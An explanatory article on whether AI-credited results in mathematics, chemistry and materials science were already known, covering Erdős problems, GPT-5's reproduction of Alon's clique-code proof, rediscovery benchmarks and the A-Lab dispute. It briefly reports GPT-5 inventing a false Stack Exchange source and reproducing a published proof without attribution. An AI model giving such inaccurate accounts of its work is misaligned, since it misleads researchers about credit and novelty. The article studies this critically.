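Problem 333 had the most direct precedent, a 1977 paper by Erdős himself and Donald Newman. Erdős had asked about sets A of whole numbers with density zero, meaning that their share of the numbers up to N shrinks to zero as N grows. He wanted to know whether there is always a set B, with far fewer than √N members up to N, such that every member of A is a sum of two members of B. Around the turn of the year, a solution by GPT-5.2 Pro attracted attention on social media as perhaps the first Erdős problem that AI had solved entirely on its own. The DeepMind team corrected this on Bloom's site, because Aletheia had already found the answer in the 1977 paper. Feng and colleagues regard the announcement as an honest oversight.

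The theorem in the 1977 paper nearly answers the question by itself. A set B with m members has only about m²/2 sums of pairs. If m is less than half of √N, these sums cover at most about an eighth of the numbers up to N. There are too few such sets B to account for more than a tiny fraction of the possible sets A, if A is not too small. Most sets A with about N^0.6 members therefore need a B with at least √N/2 members. Combining one such set A for each of a rapidly growing series of values of N gives an infinite example. The combined set still has density zero, and the answer to Erdős's question is no. Erdős and Newman only alluded to the combining step, as a familiar process.

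The precedent for Problem 397 was less obvious because it was in a competition archive. The problem concerns the number of ways to choose m things from 2m, which is 6 for m = 2, 20 for m = 3 and 70 for m = 4. Erdős and Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways for a product of such numbers to equal another such product, with no m used twice. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro found infinitely many ways, and Harmonic's system Aristotle formalized the proof. People hailed it as an original solution, but Aletheia had found the same family of examples in December.

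The smallest example in the family is C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49). The first two factors multiply to 20 × 70 = 1,400 on the left and 6 × 924 = 5,544 on the right, a ratio of 25/99. The remaining factors, C(50) and C(49), have the ratio 99/25, because C(x)/C(x − 1) = 2(2x − 1)/x, so the two sides are equal. The same calculation works for every k from 3 upwards, with k, 2k − 2 and 8k² − 8k + 2 on the left and k − 1, 2k and 8k² − 8k + 1 on the right.

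Readers then matched the problem to the third question on the first day of a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The contestants had to find infinitely many pairs of products whose quotient is 2012, whereas Erdős and Graham's question needs a quotient of 1. The difference is small, because multiplying the two sides of one pair with quotient 2012 by the two sides of the examples above, with larger and larger k, gives infinitely many others. Feng and colleagues call the two problems essentially identical, and note that a visitor to the online forum that archives the test had complained that the question was "too easy". They take this as a sign that an open Erdős problem can be completely elementary. The contest problem had been online for more than a decade, so it could have been in either model's training data.

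The precedent for problem 281 was two theorems that nobody had combined. The problem starts with an infinite list of whole numbers. For each number in the list, one chooses a remainder and strikes out every whole number that leaves that remainder when divided by it. Suppose the numbers left over have density zero whatever remainders one chooses. Erdős asked whether, for any given ε, some finite part of the list is then enough to bring the density of the numbers left over below ε for every choice of remainders. GPT-5.2 Pro proved in January 2026 that it is.

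A reader of Bloom's site then noticed a second route. Harold Davenport and Erdős had studied the case in which every chosen remainder is 0, which removes all multiples of the numbers in the list. Their theorem implies that if this leaves a set of density zero, then a long enough finite part of the list leaves a set of density less than ε. A theorem by Claude Ambrose Rogers shows that, for any finite list, choosing 0 every time leaves the largest possible share. Every other choice of remainders for that finite part therefore also leaves less than ε.

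The answer thus followed in a few lines from theorems published decades earlier, one of them by Erdős. But Tao called the two proofs different, and Feng and colleagues agree. They list problem 281 among the results that turned out to be redundant with the literature, though they also keep it in their table of novel AI solutions. Both descriptions are defensible, because the theorem followed easily from earlier work but GPT-5.2 Pro proved it a different way.

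Nobody has reported an earlier solution to problem 728, which concerns when one product of factorials divides another. GPT-5.2 Pro solved it in January 2026, and Aristotle again supplied the formal proof. Kevin Barreto, who worked on the DeepMind study and was partly responsible for the results on problems 205, 401, 728 and 729, stresses in that study that the arguments closely follow earlier human ones. The solutions to 401, 728 and 729 seem to draw on work by Carl Pomerance, who had proved similar results by similar methods and later took up these problems himself. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes problem 728 as open but minor. A specialist who knew Pomerance's work would have recognised the method, although a literature search for the exact statement would have found nothing.

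### Two solutions with new methods

Two results from the spring of 2026 differ from the others because experts judged their methods, as well as their answers, to be new. Problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, which are sets such as the primes in which no number divides another. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi took primitive sets whose members are all larger than x and asked whether the sum of 1/(a log a) over the members a can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. GPT-5.4 Pro proved in April 2026 that the answer is yes.

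The main idea is easiest to explain as a random walk that starts from a number and repeatedly divides by a power of a prime. When the walk is at n, it divides by q with probability log p/log n, where q is a power of the prime p and divides n. These probabilities add up to 1. For n = 12, q can be 2, 4 or 3, and log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. Every number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can meet a primitive set at most once. If it starts from a suitable, very large number, it passes through each large number a with probability close to 1/(a log a). The probabilities of meeting the members of the set can't add up to more than 1, which gives the bound.

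The identity behind these probabilities is a standard fact of number theory, but Tao and Lichtman considered its use here new. Specialists, including Lichtman, had worked on such sums for years and had begun by translating them into probabilities in a different way. Nobody had explicitly linked the divisors of a number to this kind of random process. This is stronger evidence of novelty than a failed search by people who don't know the field, because the specialists would have known of an earlier proof and had looked for one themselves.

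The unit distance problem is much more famous. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. A suitably scaled square grid does better, because some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a grid point has neighbours at distance √65 in many directions. But the gain is small, and Erdős conjectured that for any fixed δ > 0, every arrangement gives fewer than n^(1+δ) pairs once n is large enough.

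In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. Liu reports that its construction comes from algebraic number theory and combines number fields, which are number systems that extend the fractions, with an argument that goes back to Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich. The ingredients were old, as they were for problem 1196. The new step was to apply them to a question in plane geometry that many people had approached by other means. Nine mathematicians, including Noga Alon, Gowers and Bloom, checked the proof and wrote an explanation of it. Bloom had also corrected the claim about ten problems in October 2025, so he was unlikely to accept such announcements without checking them.

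According to Liu, many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a leading journal because the method is new. A few days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. If so, more than one system could find the idea, but the claim of independence is Anthropic's own, and OpenAI's result was already public when Anthropic made it.

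### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. They belong to 372 families of results, each of which can include a main theorem, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and selected from its answers, so, as Jiang and colleagues point out, neither the number of manuscripts nor the number of families gives a success rate. They also note that counting papers is not the same as counting independent discoveries.

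No reader is known to have traced any of these manuscripts to an earlier publication. Liu, writing in November, and Jiang and colleagues, whose survey runs to 20 October, describe no such case. But this is weak evidence that all the results are new, because neither set out to compare the collection with the literature, and the manuscripts had been public for only a few weeks. Van Doorn recognised problem 935 within days because he had posted the construction himself, but an old paper in an unrelated field may take much longer to find.

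The known faults concern whether the results are correct, not whether they are new. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry, leaving 719, because they shared a sign error that invalidated a construction they relied on. Liu adds that OpenAI revised fourteen others within days and that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. He also reports that OSVerify, a checking system he helped develop, found mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints.

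Searching the literature for OpenAI's whole collection would be a very large task. It has 372 families, many in technical fields where few people know the literature well. The DeepMind team needed its own specialists and outside experts to settle the status of thirteen short problems, and still had to reclassify one after publication. OpenAI's collection also credits its manuscripts to "OpenAI" and lists no human authors. Feng and colleagues had argued in February that mathematical papers should always list people as their authors, partly because somebody has to take responsibility for the attributions.

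## When a model produces a known proof, did it remember the proof or work it out?

A remembered proof can look the same as one the model worked out, so researchers have to rely on other evidence, mainly when the earlier proof appeared and how the model arrived at its own. In the best-documented case, a 2025 proof about error-correcting codes, GPT-5 more likely remembered the proof than worked it out. But models have worked out a few known results, mostly ones with short solutions, when researchers kept the answers from them.

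### A code that contains no cliques

Guruswami and Gopalan had been curious about the problem for years, according to their account in the November 2025 paper by Bubeck and colleagues. The problem came out of work on maximally recoverable codes, which restore lost data in as many situations as their layout allows, but nobody had published it as a question about those codes.

A graph on n points can be written as a string of n(n − 1)/2 zeros and ones, one digit for each possible link, with a 1 if the link is present. Adding two strings modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0, gives the links that belong to exactly one of the two graphs. A binary linear code is a set of strings closed under this addition. Guruswami and Gopalan wanted a code that contains no cliques, where a clique is a graph that links every pair within some group of two or more points and has no other links. An ordinary error-correcting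 code must instead exclude nonzero strings with very few ones.

The code consists of the graphs that pass every parity check. Each check is a list of links, and a graph passes if it contains an even number of them. Each extra check makes the code smaller, so the goal is to find r(n), the smallest number of checks that makes every clique fail at least one.

For three points, one check is enough if it lists all three links. Every clique is either a single link or the whole triangle, so it has an odd number of links on the list and fails. Four points need two checks. With only one, the list would have to contain all six links, because each single link counts as a clique and has to fail. But then the clique on all four points would have six links on the list, an even number, and would pass. Two checks work if one lists only the link between points 3 and 4 and the other lists the remaining five.

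For larger n, choosing the lists at random shows that n checks are always enough. If a coin toss decides whether each link goes on each list, any given clique passes one check with probability 1/2 and all n checks with probability 1/2ⁿ. There are fewer than 2ⁿ cliques, so the average number that pass every check is less than one, and there must be some choice of lists for which every clique fails at least one check. GPT-5 found this argument right away, apart from a small additive constant.

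Guruswami and Gopalan asked GPT-5 whether n was the best possible value. The proof it finally gave shows only that r(n) is at least n/2, rounded down. Suppose n is even and there are only n/2 − 1 checks. Each point i gets a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the point belongs to a chosen group and 0 if not. The product xᵢxⱼ is 1 exactly when both points belong to the group, so that their link is part of the group's clique. For each check, adding up these products modulo 2 over the links on its list gives a quadratic polynomial that is 0 exactly when the clique passes the check.

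One more polynomial, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, is 0 when the group has an even number of points. It rules out groups of a single point, which would pass every other check because they have no links.

The Chevalley–Warning theorem now applies. By this theorem, polynomials over the two-element field (the numbers 0 and 1 with arithmetic modulo 2) have an even number of common zeros if their degrees add up to less than the number of variables. Here the degrees add up to 2(n/2 − 1) + 1 = n − 1, one less than the number of variables. Setting every variable to 0 gives one common zero, so there must be another. This second zero describes a group with an even number of points, at least two, whose clique passes every check. So n/2 − 1 checks are too few. For odd n, one can leave out a point and apply the result for n − 1.

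The theorem has a short proof over this field. Adding 1 to each polynomial and multiplying the results gives a product that equals 1 at every common zero and 0 everywhere else. Its degree is less than n, so each of its terms lacks at least one variable. Changing that variable does not affect the term, so each term equals 1 at an even number of points. The same is true of their sum modulo 2, so the number of common zeros is even.

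### Alon's earlier proof

Guruswami and Gopalan then found, without GPT-5, a construction that uses exactly n/2 checks, rounded down, which settled the problem. They were excited, particularly because half of the solution came from an AI system. But they soon learned that Alon (2023) had already proved the same result in *Graph-Codes*. He reached it from a question about families of graphs, and his paper proves the lower bound by the same argument as GPT-5. His construction for the other half differs from theirs. He divides the points into the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, and gives each pair a check that lists the link within the pair and every link from the pair to a later point. The two checks for four points above are built this way.

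After learning of Alon's paper, they asked GPT-5 Pro in a new conversation whether it knew anything about the question. It gave the correct value, sketched Alon's construction and the Chevalley–Warning argument, and cited Theorem 1.6 of the paper. They concluded that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's proof the first time without identifying its source.

The dates fit this explanation, since Alon's paper had been public since January 2023. The match between the proofs is harder to interpret, because anyone who writes the checks as quadratic polynomials modulo 2 might well think of Chevalley–Warning, a classical theorem about such systems. The linear polynomial is better evidence of memory because the proof works without it. Without it, the degrees add up to n − 2, so the number of common zeros is still even. The empty group and the n single points account for n + 1 of them, an odd number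 when n is even, so there must be another with at least two points. If GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as Alon's, as Guruswami and Gopalan report, it included a step that another author might have left out. This is only modest evidence for memory, because an extra equation is also a natural way to exclude single points.

The evidence that GPT-5 worked out the proof comes from its earlier attempts. Its first answer was n, up to a constant, backed by faulty arguments. One reply included the claim that Guruswami or Gopalan had asked the question on a Stack Exchange forum and received the answer n. Both parts of the claim were false. Another reply introduced the quadratic polynomials but relied on different groups of points always giving different results on the checks. This would require at least n checks, but it is false for three points, because one check has only two possible results for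 eight groups. GPT-5 produced the correct proof only after receiving objections. On other runs, it set up the same polynomials and derived weaker bounds from them.

A model reciting a stored text would be unlikely to have made these mistakes. But a model's weights can keep the idea of an argument without its details, and a partly remembered proof would produce similar false starts. The citation GPT-5 Pro supplied later doesn't settle the question either, because the published exchange doesn't show whether the model recalled it or found it through a web search. Memory of at least the main idea still seems the best explanation, because the finished proof matched the published one so closely. A search of GPT-5's training data might show whether it included the paper, but OpenAI has not released that data.

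### "Subconscious plagiarism"

Feng and colleagues use this phrase for unattributed reproduction, without implying that the system has a subconscious or intends to deceive. Their point is that the copying can leave no trace. Aletheia's logs, for example, could not show what the underlying model had learned in training, perhaps from a later text that repeated an argument. Such a text exists for the clique problem. Alon repeats the proof in a survey of lectures from 2025, also called *Graph-Codes*, although that is probably too recent for GPT-5 to have learned from it.

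Feng and colleagues note that AI-generated mathematics gives people the extra work of checking for possible plagiarism, and that claims about AI "accelerating science" tend to leave out the time this takes.

One reply is that people also mistake forgotten memories for new ideas, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. In 1976 an American court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied an older song in "My Sweet Lord". Mathematicians can also hear an idea in a seminar and years later sincerely believe they came up with it.

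This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks that unattributed reproduction makes a model uniquely dishonest, but it is less reassuring to the model's users. A mathematician who forgets a source usually works among colleagues who read the same papers, and one of them may recognise the idea. A model draws on far more text than anyone could read, so its user may never have come across the source. Guruswami and Gopalan are experienced researchers, but they did not know the earlier proof, which was in a paper about graphs. The reply also doesn't affect credit, because Alon proved the theorem first even if GPT-5 worked it out independently.

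### A paper too recent for the training data

Sébastien Bubeck tried to rule out memory by choosing a recent result. On 20 August 2025 he tested GPT-5 Pro on a question from *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani, 2025), which had first appeared in March, too late to be in GPT-5's training data.

The question concerns gradient descent, a method for finding the lowest point of a function f. Each step moves from x to x − η∇f(x), where the gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction of steepest ascent and η is the step size. The function is convex, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl, and L-smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. For any step size below 2/L, f(x) is known to fall towards its minimum. Barzilai and colleagues asked whether each step lowers f(x) by no more than the step before. If not, progress can stall and then pick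 up again, and someone watching the values might stop too early.

The answer depends on the step size. For example, let f(t) be t²/2 up to t = 1 and the straight line t − 1/2 after that, so that L = 1. With step size η = 1.9 and a start at t = −1.8, the first three values of f are 1.62, 1.12 and 0.04. The second step lowers the value by 1.08, about twice as much as the first. Barzilai and colleagues use this function to show that the property can fail for every step size between 1.75/L and 2/L.

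The first version of their paper proved that the property holds for step sizes up to 1/L, which left the range from 1/L to 1.75/L undecided. The second version, of 2 April 2025, extended the proof to 1.75/L. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked it to improve the condition on the step size. After about 17 and a half minutes, it returned a proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L, which Bubeck checked and found correct.

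The proofs differ in how they use the gradients g₀, g₁ and g₂ at three successive points. GPT-5's proof combines standard inequalities that involve only g₀ and g₁. It shows that the first improvement exceeds the second by at least (1.5/L − η) times the squared distance between g₀ and g₁, which can't be negative if η is at most 1.5/L. The human proof applies one inequality to all three pairs of points and adds the results with weights of 3/2, 1/2 and 1/2. Without the terms that contain g₂, this proof also reaches only 1.5/L. Those terms raise the limit to 1.75/L because g₂ can't be close to both g₀ and g₁ when those two are far apart.

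Bubeck announced the result on X that month as evidence that GPT-5 could do new mathematics, and described what happens between 1/L and 1.75/L as an open problem. Critics replied that the second version had solved it completely more than four months earlier. Bubeck acknowledged the second version further down in his thread, but the claim of new mathematics spread without that acknowledgment. By November he was describing the experiment more modestly, as a test of whether GPT-5 could reproduce a known result, and it appears in the paper in a chapter on independent rediscovery.

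The experiment is a much better test of memory than the clique case. The dates rule out the paper being in the training data, and Bubeck also inspected the reasoning traces to confirm that GPT-5 had not searched the web. The weaker answer is also good evidence that GPT-5 worked out the proof, since a model that had seen the second version would probably have given 1.75/L.

But GPT-5 had a lot of help. The first version of the paper gave it the question, a proof to improve and the upper limit of 1.75/L. The inequalities are in textbooks, and Bubeck describes GPT-5's proof as a more canonical variant of the one in the first version. He estimates that some experts could have found it in a few hours and most would have needed a few days. He says this was the first paper he tried, so he didn't pick the best of many attempts, but one success doesn't show how often such attempts would work.

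Bubeck adds that internal OpenAI models, which can reason for hours, derived the optimal 1.75/L without being given the first version. He doesn't include their proof or explain how he kept the published answer from them, so this claim is harder to assess than the one about GPT-5 Pro.

### Black-hole symmetries after a warm-up

Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at Vanderbilt University and OpenAI, ran a similar test on his own research. Lupsasca (2025), in *Why there is no Love in black holes*, studies waves around a rotating black hole that don't change with time and look the same from every side of its axis. The simplest such wave, ψ, satisfies the equation

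∂ᵣ(Δ ∂ᵣψ) + ∂ₓ((1 − x²) ∂ₓψ) = 0, with Δ = r² − 2Mr + a².

Here r measures the distance from the centre, x is the cosine of the angle from the axis, M is the black hole's mass and a describes its rotation. Lupsasca found three symmetries of this equation, which are operations that turn any solution into another. They help explain why tides don't deform black holes, or in technical terms why their "Love numbers" are zero.

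Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of the equation. After about five minutes, it wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. He then opened a new conversation and began with the same problem in empty, flat space, which GPT-5 Pro solved in ten and a half minutes. When he repeated the question about the black hole in the same conversation, it found all three symmetries in 18 minutes. Lupsasca states that the model had no access to his paper.

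The failed attempt suggests that GPT-5 Pro hadn't simply memorized the answer. But the warm-up was a very large hint, because the black-hole equation is the flat-space equation in different coordinates, as Lupsasca's paper had shown. In flat space, let ρ be the distance from the axis and z the height along it. Replacing ρ with √((1 − x²)Δ) and z with (r − M)x turns any solution of the flat equation into a solution of the black-hole equation. For instance, ψ = z solves the flat equation, and ψ = (r − M)x solves the black-hole equation because the equation's two terms become 2(r − M)x and −2(r − M)x, which cancel. The same substitution turns the symmetries of the flat equation into symmetries of the black-hole equation.

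Lupsasca had first found the symmetries by a long, tedious calculation and only later noticed this shortcut. He could choose the right warm-up because he already knew the answer. He thinks GPT-5 Pro may have used the change of coordinates or looked for a curved version of the flat symmetries. He also thinks the formulas are too structured to be a lucky guess. But he writes that the warm-up may have primed "retrieval or internal pattern activation", so he doesn't rule out memory.

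Some of the necessary knowledge was already in print. Physicists have long used these coordinates, called Weyl coordinates. *Hidden Symmetry of Vanishing Love* (2021) had described a related but different symmetry of black holes with the same algebraic structure, so the general form of the answer was familiar. The physicist Penna had independently released similar results for the simple type of wave in the test shortly before Lupsasca finished his paper. GPT-5 Pro can also give different answers to the same question, so one failure and one success can't show how much the warm-up contributed. A stricter experiment would have repeated the question many times with and without the warm-up.

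### What a rediscovery shows about a model

Bubeck argues for such tests on the grounds that a model that can get from the first version of a paper to the second could have sped up the research. This is a sensible way to study research ability when the true answer is known. In his example, however, GPT-5 got only about halfway to the second version's result, which the human authors reached within a few weeks.

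Tests of this kind also spare the model a difficult part of research, finding a question that is worth asking and possible to answer. Barzilai and colleagues posed their question without knowing whether the answer would be neat or accessible to standard methods, while Bubeck could assume both. A problem that is really open doesn't give the model this advantage. Ernest Ryu, an optimization specialist who had criticized the August announcement, later tried GPT-5 on an open problem about Yurii Nesterov's faster form of gradient descent. OpenAI reports that he chose it because he suspected it had a simple solution that nobody had found.

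Many proofs also combine memory and derivation. In the November paper, Timothy Gowers describes asking GPT-5 whether a certain set of functions is compact, which roughly means that every sequence in the set has a subsequence that converges. The set consists of the functions that lie below a Gaussian bell curve and whose Fourier transforms do too. GPT-5 gave a proof in 22 seconds using the Kolmogorov–Riesz lemma, which Gowers had not heard of. He confirmed that the lemma exists, and he estimates that the answer saved him one to three hours. GPT-5 must have learned the lemma somewhere, but it still had to recognise that the lemma applied to his question.

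Gowers concluded in November 2025 that a language model could be expected to solve problems that need only the standard tricks of a field, even problems that a mathematician from outside the field would find hard. He did not yet expect one to have the main idea for a problem that needed more. He wrote this before the new methods for problem 1196 and the unit distance problem, but it still describes the rediscoveries here well, because Chevalley–Warning, the inequalities for gradient descent and the black-hole coordinates are all standard tools for specialists.

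### Measuring rediscovery

The benchmark in *OpenFrontiers*, from October 2026, tests rediscovery on many problems. It contains 110 research questions in mathematics that remained open into 2026 and now have solutions, and 90 that are still open. The published results cover 40 of the solved problems and ten of the open ones. Seven AI agents had three hours for each problem and had to submit a formal proof in Lean, which counted only if two independent checkers accepted it.

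Each agent tried every problem under three conditions. In the closed-book condition, it could not look anything up. With frozen retrieval, it could search mathematical papers, Wikipedia and a few other sources, but only as they stood before 6 January 2026, a week before the earliest solution. With the live web, it could read anything, including the published solutions.

A late publication date doesn't rule out memory. AI systems had produced the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 solutions, and OpenAI models were involved in 46 of these. A newer model from the same company may have learned from that work before anyone published it. The benchmark therefore also reports a stricter score for each agent, which excludes solutions from the agent's own model family and any that appeared before its training cut-off.

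Agents often gave up within minutes, so the researchers also ran a version in which the software repeatedly prompted the agents to continue. The table shows how many of the 40 solved problems each agent managed in that version.

| Agent's model | Closed-book | Frozen retrieval | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 |
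| GPT-6-luna | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

By the stricter score, GPT-6.1-sol solved four of 15 problems closed-book and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved three of 30. Including the runs without reminders, 5 percent of closed-book attempts succeeded (28 of 560), compared with 32 percent of attempts on the live web (181 of 560). The older literature made no consistent difference.

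The agents' successes without access to the solutions also came mostly from a few easy problems. Of the 53 successes in the closed-book and frozen-retrieval runs, 44 were on the same three problems, which people had solved with short constructions. The agents solved only one of the 21 problems that the researchers rated most important, and they solved it only once.

With live web access, the agent succeeded 181 times, 167 of them after opening a page with the solution. For example, a Google DeepMind system had already solved Erdős problem 152, and a Lean proof had been public since April. The agent solved the problem in none of the 28 attempts without access to the solution and in 11 of the 14 with live web access, each time after opening the problem's page or its discussion thread, which links to the proof.

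The closed-book scores probably understate what the models can work out, because an agent may find the right argument and still fail to write it in Lean within three hours. They also show that a model can fail to reproduce a solution that was in its training data. Of the 40 solutions, 35 had appeared by September 2026, the cut-off the benchmark gives for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but the model solved only two of those 35 problems in the closed-book condition. Its training data may have ended earlier, since the benchmark uses a model's release date when the developer publishes no cut-off.

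## Which AI discoveries in chemistry, materials science and biology were already known?

In the laboratory sciences, most of the disputed AI discoveries were near matches to known results. Insilico Medicine's 2019 drug candidate resembled a marketed drug. Most of the "novel" compounds that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported in 2023 were probably already known, and the compound Microsoft chose to demonstrate its MatterGen model belongs to a series known since 1971. Google's AI co-scientist also matched an existing biological finding, but that finding was still unpublished, although most of the information needed to reach it was in print.

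These cases are harder to judge than the Erdős problems because chemists disagree about how different a substance must be from known ones to count as new, while mathematicians usually agree on what a theorem states.

### A drug candidate that resembled ponatinib

In September 2019, Alex Zhavoronkov and colleagues at Insilico Medicine, a drug-discovery company, reported that their model GENTRL had designed inhibitors of DDR1 in 21 days. DDR1 is a kinase enzyme involved in fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. The team made six of the molecules. Four blocked the enzyme in biochemical tests, and two of those also worked in cells. The team then tested the best one, Compound 1, in mice. A later review, *Current status of computational approaches for small molecule drug discovery*, calls the result a "breakthrough discovery".

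That same month, the chemist Pat Walters compared Compound 1 with known drugs in *Dissecting the Hype With Cheminformatics* (2019), a post on his blog, Practical Cheminformatics. The closest was ponatinib, which its developers designed to block another kinase, BCR-ABL. Ponatinib also blocks several other kinases, including DDR1, and a 2013 paper had already reported how well many of its chemical relatives did so. According to the notebook for the post, ponatinib acts on DDR1 at a concentration of 9 nanomolar, compared with the 10 nanomolar that Zhavoronkov and colleagues had reported for Compound 1.

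Chemists usually judge similarity by computer, and Walters used two methods. The first, a similarity search, typically breaks each molecule into small fragments, such as an atom with its immediate neighbours, and compares the two lists. A common score, the Tanimoto coefficient, divides the number of shared fragments by the number of distinct fragments across both molecules. If one molecule has 40 fragments, another has 50 and they share 30, there are 60 distinct fragments and the score is 0.5. Walters also searched for the largest piece of structure that Compound 1 shared with each drug. Both methods ranked the same two molecules at the top but gave different results for some of the others.

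Such disagreement is common. Orsi, Probst and colleagues (2023) note in *Alchemical analysis of FDA approved drugs* that the many measures of similarity produce a confusing number of possible comparisons. No similarity score marks the point at which a molecule counts as new, and similar molecules can behave very differently. Methanol and ethanol differ by only one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, but methanol is much more toxic.

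Walters and Murcko (2020) raised the resemblance to ponatinib in *Assessing the impact of generative AI on medicinal chemistry*, published in *Nature Biotechnology*, where the original claim had appeared. They disclosed a commercial interest, as Walters worked for Relay Therapeutics, another drug-discovery company, and Murcko sat on its board. Zhavoronkov and his coauthor Alán Aspuru-Guzik replied in the same journal.

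Insilico had trained GENTRL partly on known DDR1 inhibitors and other kinase inhibitors, so the resemblance is not surprising. A model trained on such molecules tends to generate similar ones, as a medicinal chemist might. But compound 1 was a different molecule from ponatinib, and it inhibited DDR1. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that a model can quickly produce a usable drug candidate, but much weaker evidence that the model had found a new way to block DDR1.

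### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The next large dispute concerned inorganic solids, which include ceramics, pigments and battery electrodes. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The researchers chose 58 target compounds from the Materials Project, a database of computed materials. Language models trained on published syntheses proposed recipes, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the products with X-rays. Other models were used to identify what each product contained from these measurements.

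The A-Lab tried 355 recipes in 17 days and, according to the paper, made 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 targets, or 71 percent. Two more succeeded after people reground the samples and heated them to higher temperatures. To the best of the team's knowledge, 52 of the targets had no previously reported synthesis.

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon wrote on X that the paper had "very serious problems". According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then contacted him and suggested a fuller analysis. The resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concludes that none of the A-Lab's products was new when the original paper came out.

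The critics used software to read the curves off published graphs and reconstruct the X-ray measurements, which gave poorer data than the originals. They claim that known materials explain the data better, but not that their own interpretations are definitive. They examined all 43 products in the paper and counted faults in the 36 that contained more than 50 percent of the target by weight.

| Fault | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
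|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray data very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence for the predicted arrangement of atoms, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| Correctly identified, but already reported | 3 |

Many compounds had more than one fault, and 35 of the 36 had at least one.

The most common fault involves disorder. In table salt (sodium chloride), the metal atoms sit on a regular grid. If potassium randomly replaces some of the sodium, the grid stays the same, but each site may hold either metal. Chemists call this a solid solution, and potassium can replace any proportion of the sodium, from none to all. In an ordered compound, the two metals would instead occupy separate sites in a repeating pattern.

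Standard calculations of a crystal's energy need a definite atom on every site, so the Materials Project contains only ordered structures, even for materials that are disordered in reality. The A-Lab team used as candidates the entries marked "theoretical", meaning that they did not appear in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main catalogue of crystals that people have made. An ordered version of a well-known disordered material can easily get this label, because the catalogue contains only the disordered version.

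The team also removed compositions that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of syntheses extracted from more than 24,000 publications. But the same material can appear under different formulas. One A-Lab target was Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, and the catalogue lists a disordered compound as Pb₂SnSbO₆.₅. Doubling the second formula gives the first with its elements in a different order. A search would miss this match unless it compared the proportions of the elements.

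### Why a diffraction pattern can mislead

The A-Lab identified its products by powder X-ray diffraction. X-rays reflect from the layers of atoms in a crystal, and at certain angles the reflections reinforce one another and produce a peak. The angles depend on the distances between layers, and the heights of the peaks depend on which atoms occupy which positions. Changing the elements without changing the arrangement of atoms often moves the peaks only slightly.

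An ordered crystal can produce extra peaks in a diffraction pattern because its repeating arrangement of atoms is longer or less symmetrical. One A-Lab product was supposed to be an ordered compound, Mg₃NiO₄. Leeman and colleagues calculated that this compound should produce a peak at about 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern has none there. It looks like the pattern of magnesium oxide with nickel randomly replacing some of the magnesium, a mixture that chemists had studied for years.

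The size of the crystal's basic cube supports this. The cube is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in a solid solution of the two, the width usually changes in proportion to the share of each metal. The cube in the A-Lab's sample was 4.203 ångströms wide, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide. This corresponds to the recipe's ratio of three magnesium atoms to each nickel atom. The robots had combined the ingredients as planned, but the metals were disordered.

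X-ray diffraction could hardly distinguish the predicted ordered compound, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, from the known disordered one, because their calculated patterns are almost identical. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin atom has 50 electrons and an antimony atom 51, so swapping the two barely changes the pattern. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measured pattern with the known compound and some tin oxide. Four other A-Lab products belong to the same family, and chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. They are related to Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used in several variants.

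Software can also produce a good fit to the wrong structure. In Rietveld refinement, the usual method of analysis, a program adjusts a proposed structure until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A less symmetrical structure has more adjustable quantities, so it can fit better without being correct. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material must also try to explain the data with leftover starting powder and every known material that might have formed from the same ingredients.

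Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the approach deserved publication in a leading journal but that a knowledgeable human still had to determine what the laboratory had made. She thought the approach would work better for molecular compounds, whose crystal structures usually change noticeably when their composition changes.

### "New to the prediction platform"

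Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, answered Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He conceded that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

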